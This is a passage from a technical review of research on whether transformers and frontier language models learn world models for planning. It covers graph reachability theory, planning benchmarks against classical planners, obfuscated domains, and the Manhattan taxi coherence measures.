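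Wang and colleagues trained full transformers, with one to six layers and one to six attention heads, on random graphs of 100 to 500 nodes. Accuracy fell as the graphs grew. More heads made little difference, and more layers helped slightly at most. In the accurate one-layer models, nearly all the attention went to the target token, as in the simplified model. The weights also matched the theorem, since pairs that were reachable but not observed had almost the same average weight as unreachable pairs.

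They sorted the test pairs by how far the model had to go beyond observed reachability. A pair has degree 0 if the source appeared as a later node on a training path to the target, and degree 1 if only a neighbour of the source did. It has degree 2 if the lowest degree among the source's neighbours, for the same target, is 1, and degree 3 or more otherwise. In the four-node example, B to D has degree 2 and A to D has degree 3.

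In *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025), Zhong, Liao and colleagues repeated the test with one-layer transformers on 100-node graphs. The training data included every edge and 10% of the connected pairs. The last column shows results for a version also trained to predict the token after next.

| Degree | Next token only, % correct | Two tokens, best variant on degree 2, % correct |
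|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.6 | 94.6 |
| 1 | 86.6 | 90.1 |
| 2 | 63.8 | 72.6 |
| 3 | 30.8 | 43.8 |

The scores drop sharply at degree 2, as the theory predicts. They don't drop to zero, probably because a random graph often has several routes to the target, and a model that merely follows edges will sometimes follow one of them. The network's limited size is not the main reason for the drop. When Zhong and colleagues lengthened the token representations from 120 numbers to 320 on 300-node graphs, accuracy on degree-2 pairs stayed at 56%.

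Predicting two tokens helps because it trains the model to connect paths. Suppose the four-node graph also has a training path from X through Y and C to D. At X, the model must predict C two steps ahead, and it can do this by giving more weight to nodes that lead to C. B is one of them, so its weight for target D rises even though B never appeared on a path to D in training. The same update can also suggest a false edge from X to B. In the experiments the benefit outweighed this drawback, but even the best variant got fewer than half of the degree-3 pairs right.

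Another remedy is to have the model first predict a few nodes along the path. Zhang, Liu and colleagues report in *Improving Pathfinding with Anchoring Tokens* that this makes models much better at finding paths. In the small example, naming C would split the unfamiliar trip from A to D into two trips that the model has seen.

### Near-perfect play with an incomplete table

Wang and colleagues also tried Blocksworld with four blocks. They gave each of its 73 arrangements its own token and trained on 80% of all pairs. Accuracy on the remaining pairs was close to 100%. However, no test pair had a degree above 1, so the result doesn't show whether the model can combine paths.

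The weights show that the model had not learned the true reachability. Every arrangement can be reached from every other, but for 24 of the 73, the training data never showed that they lead anywhere else. These must be the 24 towers of all four blocks. A full tower allows only one move, so a path without loops can start or end there but never pass through. V therefore gave these arrangements low weights as steps towards other targets. No sensible route passes through a full tower, so the gap does no harm and no test of routes would expose it, though a question such as "can you get from this tower to that arrangement?" might.

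Accuracy is far lower with less training data. Zhong and colleagues' next-token model scored 46% on Blocksworld when trained on 100 paths of each length, and 78% with 500.

### A transformer that does connect what it has memorised

The limit does not apply to every transformer that memorises a graph. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) used a graph in which many separate chains of equal length start from one root. They trained a model to memorise every edge and to write the path from the root to some of the chain ends. They then tested it on ends whose full paths it had never seen. The first step is the hard part because the model must pick the right chain out of all of them.

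The model succeeded even on very large graphs, although by ALPINE's account it should have had to guess, because no training path leads to the new end nodes. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that the model's token representations were arranged like a map, with nodes close together if few steps separate them in the graph. To choose a chain, the model then only needs to find which chain's first node is nearest to the end node.

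ALPINE's simplified network cannot learn such a map, because each node has its own independent row of weights and nothing learned about one node carries over to another. The full transformers were free to learn one but also failed, possibly because of their training data. Noroozizadeh and colleagues presented each edge in both directions and found this critical on large graphs, whereas the ALPINE graphs have only one-way edges. Their graph also suits a map unusually well, because on separate chains the nearest node is always on the right route. In a dense one-way graph, two nodes can be close without either leading to the other.

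### Learning from attempts

The model in ALPINE only copies the paths it is given. A model trained with reinforcement learning generates its own paths and receives a reward for good ones. Developers also train reasoning models this way. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analyses two such methods on the same kind of graph as ALPINE.

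The first, policy gradient, is the basis of the methods that developers commonly use for language models. If a valid path earns a reward of 1 and an invalid one earns 0, the training loss is the same as in ordinary training on the valid paths the model has just produced, so the improvement comes from the new data. In the four-node example, a model that practises going from A to D will find the valid path by chance about a quarter of the time, and it then learns from that path that B leads to D. On graphs where it almost never succeeds by chance, it would have little to learn from. With continued training, the model settled on a single path for each pair of nodes, and its accuracy on new pairs began to fall.

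Q-learning, which is common in game-playing programs but rare for language models, can learn the missing link directly. It trains the score of each step towards the immediate reward plus the best score available at the next node. Suppose that reaching the target earns 1 and using a non-existent edge costs 1. With D as the target, the scores spread backwards:

- At C, moving to D scores 1.
- At B, moving to C earns nothing now, but 1 is available at C, so it also scores 1.
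- At A, moving to B scores 1 for the same reason, while jumping straight to D scores 1 − 1 = 0.

With this reward, B and D are no longer tied. Wang and colleagues proved that the scores converge to values that reflect the graph's true edges and reachability. If the model is instead rewarded only for a complete valid path, the scores lose all information about the graph, and in the experiments accuracy fell almost to zero.

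The proof assumes that training keeps trying every combination of target, current node and next node, which is a million combinations for 100 nodes. It also assumes a checker with access to all the edges. A validator can serve as the checker in a planning domain, but a large domain has too many combinations for any training run to try.

### Graphs in the prompt: how many layers it takes

A model that reads a new graph in its prompt has to compute reachability, because it can't look up the answer in its weights. No fixed number of layers is likely to be enough for graphs of every size, but *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that the number of layers needs to grow only slowly with the size of the graph.

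The construction starts with the graph's edges and doubles the maximum length of the known paths each round. If there is a path from i to k and one from k to j, it records a path from i to j. In the four-node graph, the first round finds paths from A to C and B to D, and the second finds one from A to D. For n nodes, the whole computation takes 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers, so a 32-layer network can handle 128 nodes and an 80-layer network about two billion.

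These figures cover only depth. The construction also needs n³ blank tokens as working space, about two million for 128 nodes and about 10²⁸ for two billion. It shows that depth is not an obstacle for graphs of moderate size, but it does not show that today's models could run it on large graphs. In this analysis, writing out steps is less efficient than adding layers, because a number of steps that grows only as log n would not be enough.

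Merrill and Sabharwal trained networks on permutations rather than graphs. The networks had to multiply long sequences of permutations of five objects, which resembles working out the state after many actions. Doubling the sequence length required about five more layers. By their fitted line, a 24-layer network can keep track of the state for about 300 steps. In this case, training found roughly what is possible in theory.

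### What training finds on graphs in the prompt

In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer that can decide whether two nodes are connected if no shortest path in the graph is longer than 3^L, where L is the number of layers. If most of the training graphs are within this limit, the network learns a correct algorithm. If too many exceed it, the network instead learns a rule of thumb based on how many edges each node has, which can make it worse even on graphs it has enough layers to solve. Standard transformers also learned the correct algorithm when the researchers removed the graphs over the limit from the training data.

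In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to name the next node on the way to a goal, with a new graph in every prompt. A model trained on random graphs did badly when it had to look further ahead, because the goal in such graphs is usually only one or two steps away. When the training data had short and long searches in equal numbers, a six-layer model became almost perfect on graphs of up to 41 nodes.

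The successful model had learned a method much like Merrill and Sabharwal's construction. For every node in parallel, it kept a set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer merged some of these sets into larger ones. Saparov and colleagues established this by altering the network's internal values and checking which changes affected the result. A model trained on searches of up to 12 steps could also handle searches of 13 and 14 steps, but not longer ones.

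As the graphs grew, fewer training runs produced a model that had learned the method, and larger networks did not need noticeably less data to learn it. Saparov and colleagues then let models write out a search step by step. This reduced the number of layers needed to a constant, which removed the limit on what the network could compute, but learning still became harder on larger graphs.

They concluded that standard training would not give future transformers the ability to search. The networks in these experiments were tiny, though, and GPT-5.6 Sol's results on the far larger Petri nets in PetriBench suggest that this forecast is too pessimistic if it covers models that reason at length. *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* finds a more specific weakness. In its controlled test on shortest paths, models handled new maps well but consistently failed when the paths were longer than those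 in training.

### From memorised graphs to planning questions

ALPINE's theorem does not explain the low scores on ACPBench Hard, or the second ability that stayed flat as models grew. The theorem concerns a fixed graph, which the model memorizes from thousands of examples. A planning question describes a new situation, and the model has to work out its states from rules in the prompt. Even perfect tables for one graph would not help a transformer with a different one.

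The tables would also be far too large. Four blocks have 73 arrangements, but ten have 58,941,091, so a table with an entry for every pair would need about 3.5 × 10¹⁵ entries. A description of the ten blocks still fits in a few lines, because it lists facts and actions instead of states. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction has the same problem as the tables, since it needs the whole graph as input. Planning is harder than finding a path in a given graph because it starts from the short description, and it is PSPACE-hard in general.

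Memorised reachability may matter more when a model has trained on the domain it is asked about. This could be one reason why the Granite model that Kokel and colleagues fine-tuned did much worse on reachability in unfamiliar domains.

Neither ALPINE nor Saparov and colleagues' search task covers facts that can never become true, because the target in both is always reachable. A model could therefore answer every question correctly without being able to recognise an unreachable target.

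## Frontier models that write long valid plans

Until recently, language models usually failed to plan from rules given in a prompt, even for problems with only a few blocks. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) found that the strongest models now solve about as many hard tasks as the best planning programs.

### 360 new tasks

Corrêa and colleagues generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, to reduce the risk that the solutions were already in a model's training data. The new Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, while PlanBench's have at most five and need at most 16 steps.

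Each model had one attempt per task and no tools. The prompt contained the domain and the task in PDDL, worked examples from two other domains, and a checklist with reminders, for example that every action must be applicable in the state where it is taken. A validator checked each plan, and any valid plan counted, regardless of length.

Three classical planners ran on the same tasks, with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each. LAMA is the usual baseline in studies of language models, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu each won a track of the 2023 competition.

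In the May 2026 version of the paper, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks, Scorpion Maidu 234, DecStar 227, GPT-5 205 and LAMA 204. GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none. The table shows how many of the 45 tasks in each domain were solved. Obfuscation, which the next part explains, does not affect the planner.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obfuscated | GPT-5 | GPT-5, obfuscated |
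|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (sandwiches for children with allergies) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (robots paint floor tiles) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (a lift carries passengers) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (vehicles collect samples and take pictures) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban (a player pushes boxes) | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
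| Spanner (a worker collects spanners to tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (vehicles deliver packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| Total | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

Gemini's lead comes from Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat the same few actions and Gemini solved 36 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu. In the other six domains combined, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 tasks and Gemini solved 156. The planners have different strengths, and the best of the three in each domain would together have solved 253 tasks. Whether the model or the planners solve more tasks therefore depends on the mix of domains. The planners also need far less computation, typically solving a task within seconds on one processor core.

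For the question of world models, the ranking matters less than the rise from 20 tasks to 205 between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.

### Domains in disguise

PlanBench's obfuscated domains make it harder for a model to rely on what it already knows about blocks or lorries. Mystery Blocksworld is a version of Blocksworld with misleading English words, such as "attack" for picking up a block and "province" for a block being clear. The name comes from an older "mystery" data set in planning research. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) also gives that data set as the inspiration for its own version.

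Earlier models failed on both this version and the one with random strings. *EvoPlan* (2026) reports that GPT-4o solved 34% of a set of ordinary Blocksworld problems and none of the problems in either of these versions. A planning program treats names as labels, so it finds the same plans whatever the words are.

Corrêa and colleagues replaced the names of all actions, objects and kinds of fact with random strings. The number of problems GPT-4.1 solved fell from 20 to zero, DeepSeek R1 fell from 157 to 93, and GPT-5 fell from 205 to 152. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 245 to 231. Even the best model gets some help from meaningful names, but it can solve almost as many problems without them.

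Memory could still have helped. Gemini's visible reasoning shows that it consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport behind the strings, but never the other four domains. A model that recognises Sokoban from its rules can draw on what it has read about the game.

Corrêa and colleagues argue that this cannot explain the whole result, because Gemini lost only seven tasks in the four domains it did not recognise, the same number as in the four it did. But GPT-5's losses suggest that recognition still mattered. GPT-5 fell from 73 solved tasks to 43 in the four domains that Gemini recognised, and from 132 to 109 in the other four. Obfuscation may therefore do the most damage in the domains where Gemini could rely on memory. GPT-5's reasoning is hidden, so we can't tell whether it recognised those domains too.

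Gemini's score in the unrecognised domains, where it solved 134 of 180 obfuscated tasks, is therefore better evidence that it plans from the rules. Memory may have helped even there, since a model can benefit from a resemblance to a familiar domain without mentioning it.

Replacing names with random strings is also a fairly mild test. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a language model to invent names that make another model's plans fail, rewarding it when a plan failed and when the new names were far in meaning from the old ones. Only the names in the task description changed, which would not affect a system that planned purely from the rules, but planning success fell by more than 70%, even on relatively easy tasks. The attacked models reasoned worse, although they still showed some understanding of the domain.

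In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave meaningless names to a growing share of the kinds of fact in Blocksworld. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40% with all of them replaced. The model never declined to give a plan, and the drop came from malformed and inapplicable actions. Familiar names had evidently helped it respect preconditions as well as choose a strategy.

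### Recent scores on PlanBench

In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built a system in which a language model translates an English problem into PDDL and revises the translation up to four times. A conventional planner then produces the plan. For comparison, they also had each model write the plan alone. The table shows the percentage of plans judged correct in three runs of 50 problems each.

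| PlanBench problems | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with a planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3 | 90.0 | 99.2 |
| Logistics | 49.3 | 100.0 | 96.8 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3 | 100.0 | 97.0 |
| Logistics with misleading names | 7.3 | 100.0 | 97.5 |

Gemini 3 Flash solves nearly all of these problems, including the disguised ones. GPT-5.4's scores are harder to believe. On its own, it averaged 28% on the four sets, while the smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 77%. La Malfa and colleagues do not say how much reasoning they allowed each model, and GPT-5.4 may have answered with little or none.

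The grading may also be unreliable, because GPT-5-mini did it rather than a validator. It compared each plan with a reference plan, both in English, so it could have rejected a valid plan that used different steps. When La Malfa and colleagues had it grade the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the scores on these sets varied by 6 to 10 points. This variation is too small to explain the gap between the two models, especially since the same judge accepted nearly all of Gemini's plans.

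Despite these problems, the middle column shows that GPT-5.4 could translate the rules of Mystery Blocksworld into PDDL that a planner solved every time, though the model usually failed to plan with those rules itself. Its planning failures alone therefore do not show that it misunderstood the domain.

### What a valid plan shows about preconditions

In a valid plan of 200 steps, every action is applicable in the state that the earlier actions produced. Corrêa and colleagues found several valid plans with more than 200 steps.

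Suppose that each step is right with probability p, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects one. The chance of 200 valid steps is then p²⁰⁰. For an even chance, the model needs

p = 0.5^(1/200) ≈ 0.9965

or about one error in 290 steps. At 97%, which was GPT-4o's accuracy on ACPBench's yes/no applicability questions, a plan of this length would survive about once in 440 attempts.

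Inapplicable actions used to be the main reason plans failed. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) tested four models without reasoning training, including GPT-4o, on 40 solvable tasks. When the models had to write a complete plan in advance, 89% of the failed plans contained an inapplicable action. Plans that were executable but missed the goal were much rarer.

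A model that writes long valid plans also probably does not ignore the facts that actions make false, as delete relaxation does. A model that ignored them might plan to pick up block A while still holding block C, and in most domains such a mistake would soon make a long plan invalid.

However, we should not read 99.65% as a model's accuracy on applicability questions, because a model that writes a plan chooses its own actions and can avoid the difficult ones. GPT-5's longest valid plan, for example, has 1,729 steps and comes from the lift domain. Any task there can be solved by serving one passenger at a time: go to the passenger's floor, let the passenger in, go to the destination, and let the passenger out. A model that follows this routine can write thousands of applicable actions without judging a doubtful case. Its errors would also not be independent, because a fault in the routine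 would recur each time the model repeated it.

The model can also correct mistakes in its reasoning before it writes the plan, so the calculation applies to the finished text and not to each judgement behind it. A plan needs only one possible action at each step, so it doesn't show whether the model knew all the possible actions, which ACPBench Hard requires it to list.

### Valid plans that are longer than necessary

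LAMA solved all 45 lift tasks with plans of at most 1,438 steps, so GPT-5's lift plan was at least 291 steps longer than necessary.

In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal. In the three-block example from the beginning, where A is on B and the goal is "C on A", this takes four steps: unstack A from B, put A down, pick up C, stack C on A. The shortest plan skips the first two. The model's first action would therefore be a wrong answer to a next-action question, even though the whole plan is valid.

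Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, measured how often Gemini 3 Pro finds a shortest plan. They used Blocksworld tasks in which the goal is a tower made of blocks from different towers, with the bottom block of the new tower already on the table. Uncovering a block with d others on top of it takes 2d steps, and moving it into place takes two more, except for the bottom one, which stays where it is. For k goal blocks, the shortest plan therefore has

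2(d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k) + 2(k − 1)

steps. If three goal blocks have none, two and four others on top of them, that makes 12 + 4 = 16.

Gemini found shortest plans for some tasks with more than 100 goal blocks. LAMA had trouble from about 25 goal blocks onwards, but Bohnet and colleagues gave it only 60 seconds per task. When they rewrote Blocksworld as an abstract graph problem, with nothing to suggest blocks or towers, Gemini still solved many of the tasks but began to fail on smaller ones than before.

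By Bohnet and colleagues' own counts, Gemini solved about 58% of the tasks but only 21% optimally. Roughly one valid plan in three was therefore as short as possible, although they describe the successful plans as lying on the theoretical minimum. Many of the other valid plans may have been only slightly too long. When each tower contained two goal blocks, so that the model could no longer clear the towers independently, it still solved about 58% of the tasks, but only 10% optimally, and its valid plans were typically 25 to 35% too long. Gemini seems to have a good method for one kind of task and to fall back on a wasteful one when that method does not fit.

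A valid plan proves that its goal is reachable, but a model that can find plans may not be able to tell when none exists. Corrêa and colleagues gave credit only for plans, so the competition tasks could not test this second ability.

### Where the model keeps track of the state

A sceptic could accept all these results and still object that the network itself does not track the world, because the long-term record of the world is in the text. A reasoning model can note the state after each action in its chain of thought. The network then only has to read the latest state, check one action and write down the next state.

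There is good evidence that the models do much of their planning in the reasoning text they write. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, solved a tenth as many tasks as GPT-5. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote far more reasoning for the obfuscated tasks than for the ordinary ones, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. Bohnet and colleagues also found signs in Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning that it simulates the moves step by step. They think the network may also hold a kind of map of the towers, but leave this open.

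However, writing steps down helps only if the model gets each one right, which requires applying the rules. Koussios and colleagues switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's internal reasoning on a quarter of their Petri net questions. Its score fell from 54% at medium effort to 26%, about what guessing would give. The model still wrote long derivations when asked to, some longer than its usual internal reasoning, but in them it often asserted the number of states or some property of the net without working it out.

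The text cannot always contain the whole state either. In a lift task with 400 passengers, recording every passenger's situation after each of 1,729 steps would take about 700,000 tokens, even at one token per passenger. That is far more than these models can write in one answer. GPT-5 must have recorded only part of the state, or followed a routine that needs little of it. If the lift carries one passenger at a time, the model only needs to know where the lift is, who is inside and who is still waiting. But to leave out the rest safely, it has to know which facts the next action depends on.

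Where the record is kept determines whether the model has a world model in the representational sense, but not in the behavioural sense, which counts the network and its notes together because both produce the plan. Valid plans can't show where the record is kept, so finding out requires examining the activations while the model reasons.

### Questions without a published score

Huang and colleagues tested only open-weight models on ACPBench Hard. For the closed frontier models of 2026, there are no published scores on the benchmark as a whole or on its applicability questions, and none on recognising unsolvable planning tasks.

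Older models were poor at recognising unsolvable problems. According to *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), o1-preview recognised 27 of 100 unsolvable Blocksworld problems and never called a solvable one impossible. With random names, it recognised 16% of the unsolvable problems and wrongly called 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible.

The four models that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested did worse, although the prompt included instructions for declaring a task unsolvable. They recognised an unsolvable task in 32 of 360 attempts. Of their 22 successes when they had to plan in advance, 13 came from a single task in which a robot's grippers could never pick anything up, which a model can detect without exploring any states. In 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks, the models wrongly declared a task unsolvable only once.

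Such figures suggest that models tend to assume a plan exists, but a different question format can produce the opposite tendency. *GraphNIAH* (2026) includes yes/no questions about whether one point in a graph can be reached from another. GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker relative of GPT-5.6 Sol, answered "no" to 84 of 100 questions and scored 16 points above guessing. On multiple-choice questions about reachability, it scored 43 points above guessing. When a weaker model says that something is impossible, or attempts a plan anyway, the question format may have influenced it as much as the problem did.

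PetriBench is the closest substitute for the missing scores. In one of its tasks, the model must decide whether a Petri net can reach a deadlock, a state in which no transition can fire. A correct "no" is a claim about every reachable state. On the hardest nets, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 92% correctly at extra-high effort, and Claude Opus 5 answered 82.5%. At medium effort, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51.5%, where guessing gives 50%. In another task, the model must decide whether a transition can always fire again later, whatever has happened before. On the hardest of these questions, at extra-high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91% and Claude Opus 5 scored 92.5%.

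Today's strongest models would therefore probably recognise many more unsolvable planning tasks than o1-preview did. But the deadlock questions all depend on one pattern. In the nets that can deadlock, several processes can wait for each other in a circle, each holding a resource that the next one needs. In the others, every process takes its resources in the same fixed order, so no such circle can form. A model that checks for this pattern has a sound argument and doesn't need to explore the states. Each unsolvable planning task can require a different argument, which the model would have to find without knowing what to look for.

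## Legal next moves without a coherent map: the Manhattan taxi experiment

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. The models almost always named a legal next turn, but no possible street map was consistent with their routes. This result challenged earlier research, from before language models could write long valid plans, that treated legal next moves as evidence that small transformers had learned the world in which the moves take place.

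### Legal moves in chess and Othello

Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, trained a transformer on 200,000 chess games written as lists of moves, without showing it a board. Given the moves so far and the square of the piece to move next, the model chose a legal destination 97.7% of the time. It was worse at finding all the legal destinations. If a piece had five, for example, only about 86% of the model's top five choices were legal. Toshniwal and colleagues expected this, because the players in the training games chose sensible moves and left most legal moves unplayed.

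In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test with Othello, a game in which players flip each other's discs by trapping them. After training on 20 million random games, the model's top choice was illegal in only 0.01% of positions. Memorised games could not explain this, because the error rate rose only to 0.02% when they removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data. They could also read the board from the model's activations, and when they edited those activations to represent a different board, the model's moves changed to fit it.

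### Why almost perfect is not almost right

Vafa and colleagues describe the world as a finite automaton. It has a finite set of states, including a start state, and a finite set of symbols. A transition function gives the next state for each state and symbol. An illegal symbol leads to a dead end, and a sequence is valid if it never gets there. Any planning task in STRIPS form gives such an automaton, with actions as symbols and progression as the transition function. The automaton for the three blocks has 22 states plus a dead end, and 24 symbols.

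A model recovers the automaton if, after any valid sequence, it can generate every valid continuation and no invalid ones. It achieves exact next-token prediction if, after any valid sequence, it gives positive probability to every legal next symbol and zero to all others. Vafa and colleagues proved that these conditions are equivalent. A sequence is valid exactly when each symbol is legal given the symbols before it, so a model that identifies the legal symbols correctly at every step can generate all the valid sequences and no others.

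The proof supports the legal-move test only when prediction is perfect. Vafa and colleagues give a counterexample for near-perfect prediction, based on the game Connect Four. In their version, two players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. The state is the number of discs in each column, and a move is legal unless its column is full.

A program that picks columns at random knows nothing about the board. Each column can hold anywhere from 0 to 1,000 discs, so the share of states in which no column is full is

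(1000/1001)⁷ ≈ 99.3%

Every move is legal in all of those states, so the program passes the legal-move test more than 99% of the time, even though it treats about 10²¹ different states as one.

### Telling two states apart

A better test checks moves further ahead. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s, implies that for any two different states of a minimal automaton (one without redundant states), some sequence is valid from one state but not from the other, though that sequence may have to be long.

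Blocksworld provides an example once there are four blocks. In one state, D is on C, C is on A and A is on B. In the other, A and B have swapped places. Both states allow only one action, "unstack D from C". After it, both allow the same two actions, putting D on the table or stacking it back on C. If D goes on the table, the next action can be "unstack C from A" with the first tower but not the second. It therefore takes three actions to tell the two towers apart.

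Vafa and colleagues define the boundary between two states as the set of sequences that are valid from the first state, invalid from the second, and valid from both if the last step is removed. Sequences that are valid from both states make up the interior, which can be enormous. For one pair of Connect Four boards, the shortest sequence in the boundary has four moves and the longest has 30.

They built two measures on this idea. For the compression measure, they take two different histories that lead to the same state and check whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. The same continuations are valid after both histories, so any continuation that the model accepts after one and rejects after the other is a mistake. The model passes if it makes no such mistakes, and its compression precision is the average of these pass-or-fail results over many states.

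For the distinction measure, they take histories that lead to two different states. Let B be the true boundary and B′ the boundary implied by the model's answers. W₁ and W₂ are the continuations that are really valid from each state, and M₁ and M₂ are those the model accepts after each history. Then

recall = |B ∩ (M₁ \ M₂)| / |B| and precision = |B′ ∩ (W₁ \ W₂)| / |B′|

A model that tracked only the top two blocks of a tower would predict the right next action for both towers above. But it would accept the same continuations after both, so its recall for this pair would be 0.

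### Taxi routes as training data

The street map in the experiment has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gives an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, such as north or south-east, with a marker at the end. The model never sees the map, so it has to use the origin and the directions so far to work out where the taxi is. A state consists of the taxi's current intersection and its destination, which makes about 21 million states.

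Vafa and colleagues prepared three sets of routes. The first contained the shortest route for each of 2.9 million real taxi rides. The second contained 31 million routes that were shortest after the researchers added random delays to the streets to imitate traffic. The third contained 91 million random walks. They report results for a model with 89 million parameters trained on the first set and for models with 1.5 billion parameters trained on the other two.

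The models appeared to plan routes well. For new pairs of origin and destination, between 96% and 99% of their routes were valid, and 97% of the routes from the model trained on shortest paths were the shortest possible. In the table, "position probe" is how often a linear probe correctly identified the current intersection from the activations.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Position probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
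|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with delays | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The trained models score similarly in the first two columns of results but very differently in the last three. The two trained on shortest paths did badly on all the new measures. The random-walk model told different states apart almost perfectly, but for half the states it accepted different continuations after two histories that led to the same place. When Vafa and colleagues limited the continuations to a single turn, its compression precision was 100%, so these failures appear only with longer continuations.

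Vafa and colleagues tried to reconstruct the map implied by each model's routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections. Their program used real streets wherever it could. When a route took a turn that does not exist, the program added a false street, placed so that the rest of the route stayed valid for as long as possible. Even for the random-walk model, the map included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers. As a check, they added random errors to valid routes at the model's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to Manhattan, so the model's errors were not just random.

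### Detours

An incoherent map matters most when something disrupts the route. Vafa and colleagues replaced some of the model's turns with other legal turns, always leaving a way to reach the destination within the length limit. The table shows the share of routes that were still valid when they chose the replacements at random.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
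| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths with delays | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

With one turn in ten replaced, the model that had found nearly every shortest route failed more than nine times out of ten. The random-walk model performed well until most of its turns were replaced. With 75% of turns replaced, it completed 74% of routes when the replacements were random and 51% when each replacement was the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability.

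Some of these failures could come from unfamiliar input rather than a faulty map, because a model trained only on shortest paths has never seen a route with a detour. But a driver with a map could find a new route from the current position, regardless of the path taken to get there.

### Seating puzzles for language models

The taxi models were trained only on routes, so their failures may reveal little about large language models. Vafa and colleagues also tested eight large language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. Each statement, such as "person A is in seat 1", rules out some of the six possible arrangements. The state is the set of arrangements that remain, and a new statement is valid if it is consistent with at least one of them.

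GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements left only one possible arrangement. But its compression precision was 0.21, meaning that in about four out of five cases, it judged at least one further statement differently depending on which of two equivalent sets of statements it had read.

Vafa and colleagues write that no model exceeded 40% on compression, and they give the maximum as 35% in their appendix. But their results table lists Qwen 1.5 110B at 53%. If the table is right, the statement in the text is wrong, though the general finding still holds because 53% is also a poor score.

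The score also makes individual judgements look worse than they were. The researchers tried five further statements for each pair of equivalent prompts, and a single disagreement meant the pair failed. If GPT-4's errors were independent, a pass rate of 21% would correspond to about 84% correct judgements. That is much weaker than its perfect score on the finished puzzles, but it still suggests considerable knowledge of the rules. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't show what current models can do.

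### How much depends on the threshold

A language model gives almost every symbol some positive probability, so researchers need a cut-off below which they count a symbol as rejected. Vafa and colleagues chose 1% and also tried other values on smaller samples. The table gives the results for the random-walk model.

| Cut-off | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
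| 10% | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01% | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.0001% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

They conclude that every model is incoherent at every cut-off. This is clearly true of the models trained on shortest paths, whose distinction recall never rose above 0.34. For the random-walk model, it is a matter of degree. With a cut-off of 0.01%, that model scored 0.79 on compression and at least 0.97 on both distinction measures, so it is much closer to the true map than the headline figure of 0.50 suggests.

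The compression measure is also strict. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations after one history, and the model failed if any turn in them fell below the cut-off after the other history. With continuations of 50 turns, the model has 1,500 chances to fail. If failures were independent, a failure rate of about one in 2,200 turns would lower the score to 50%.

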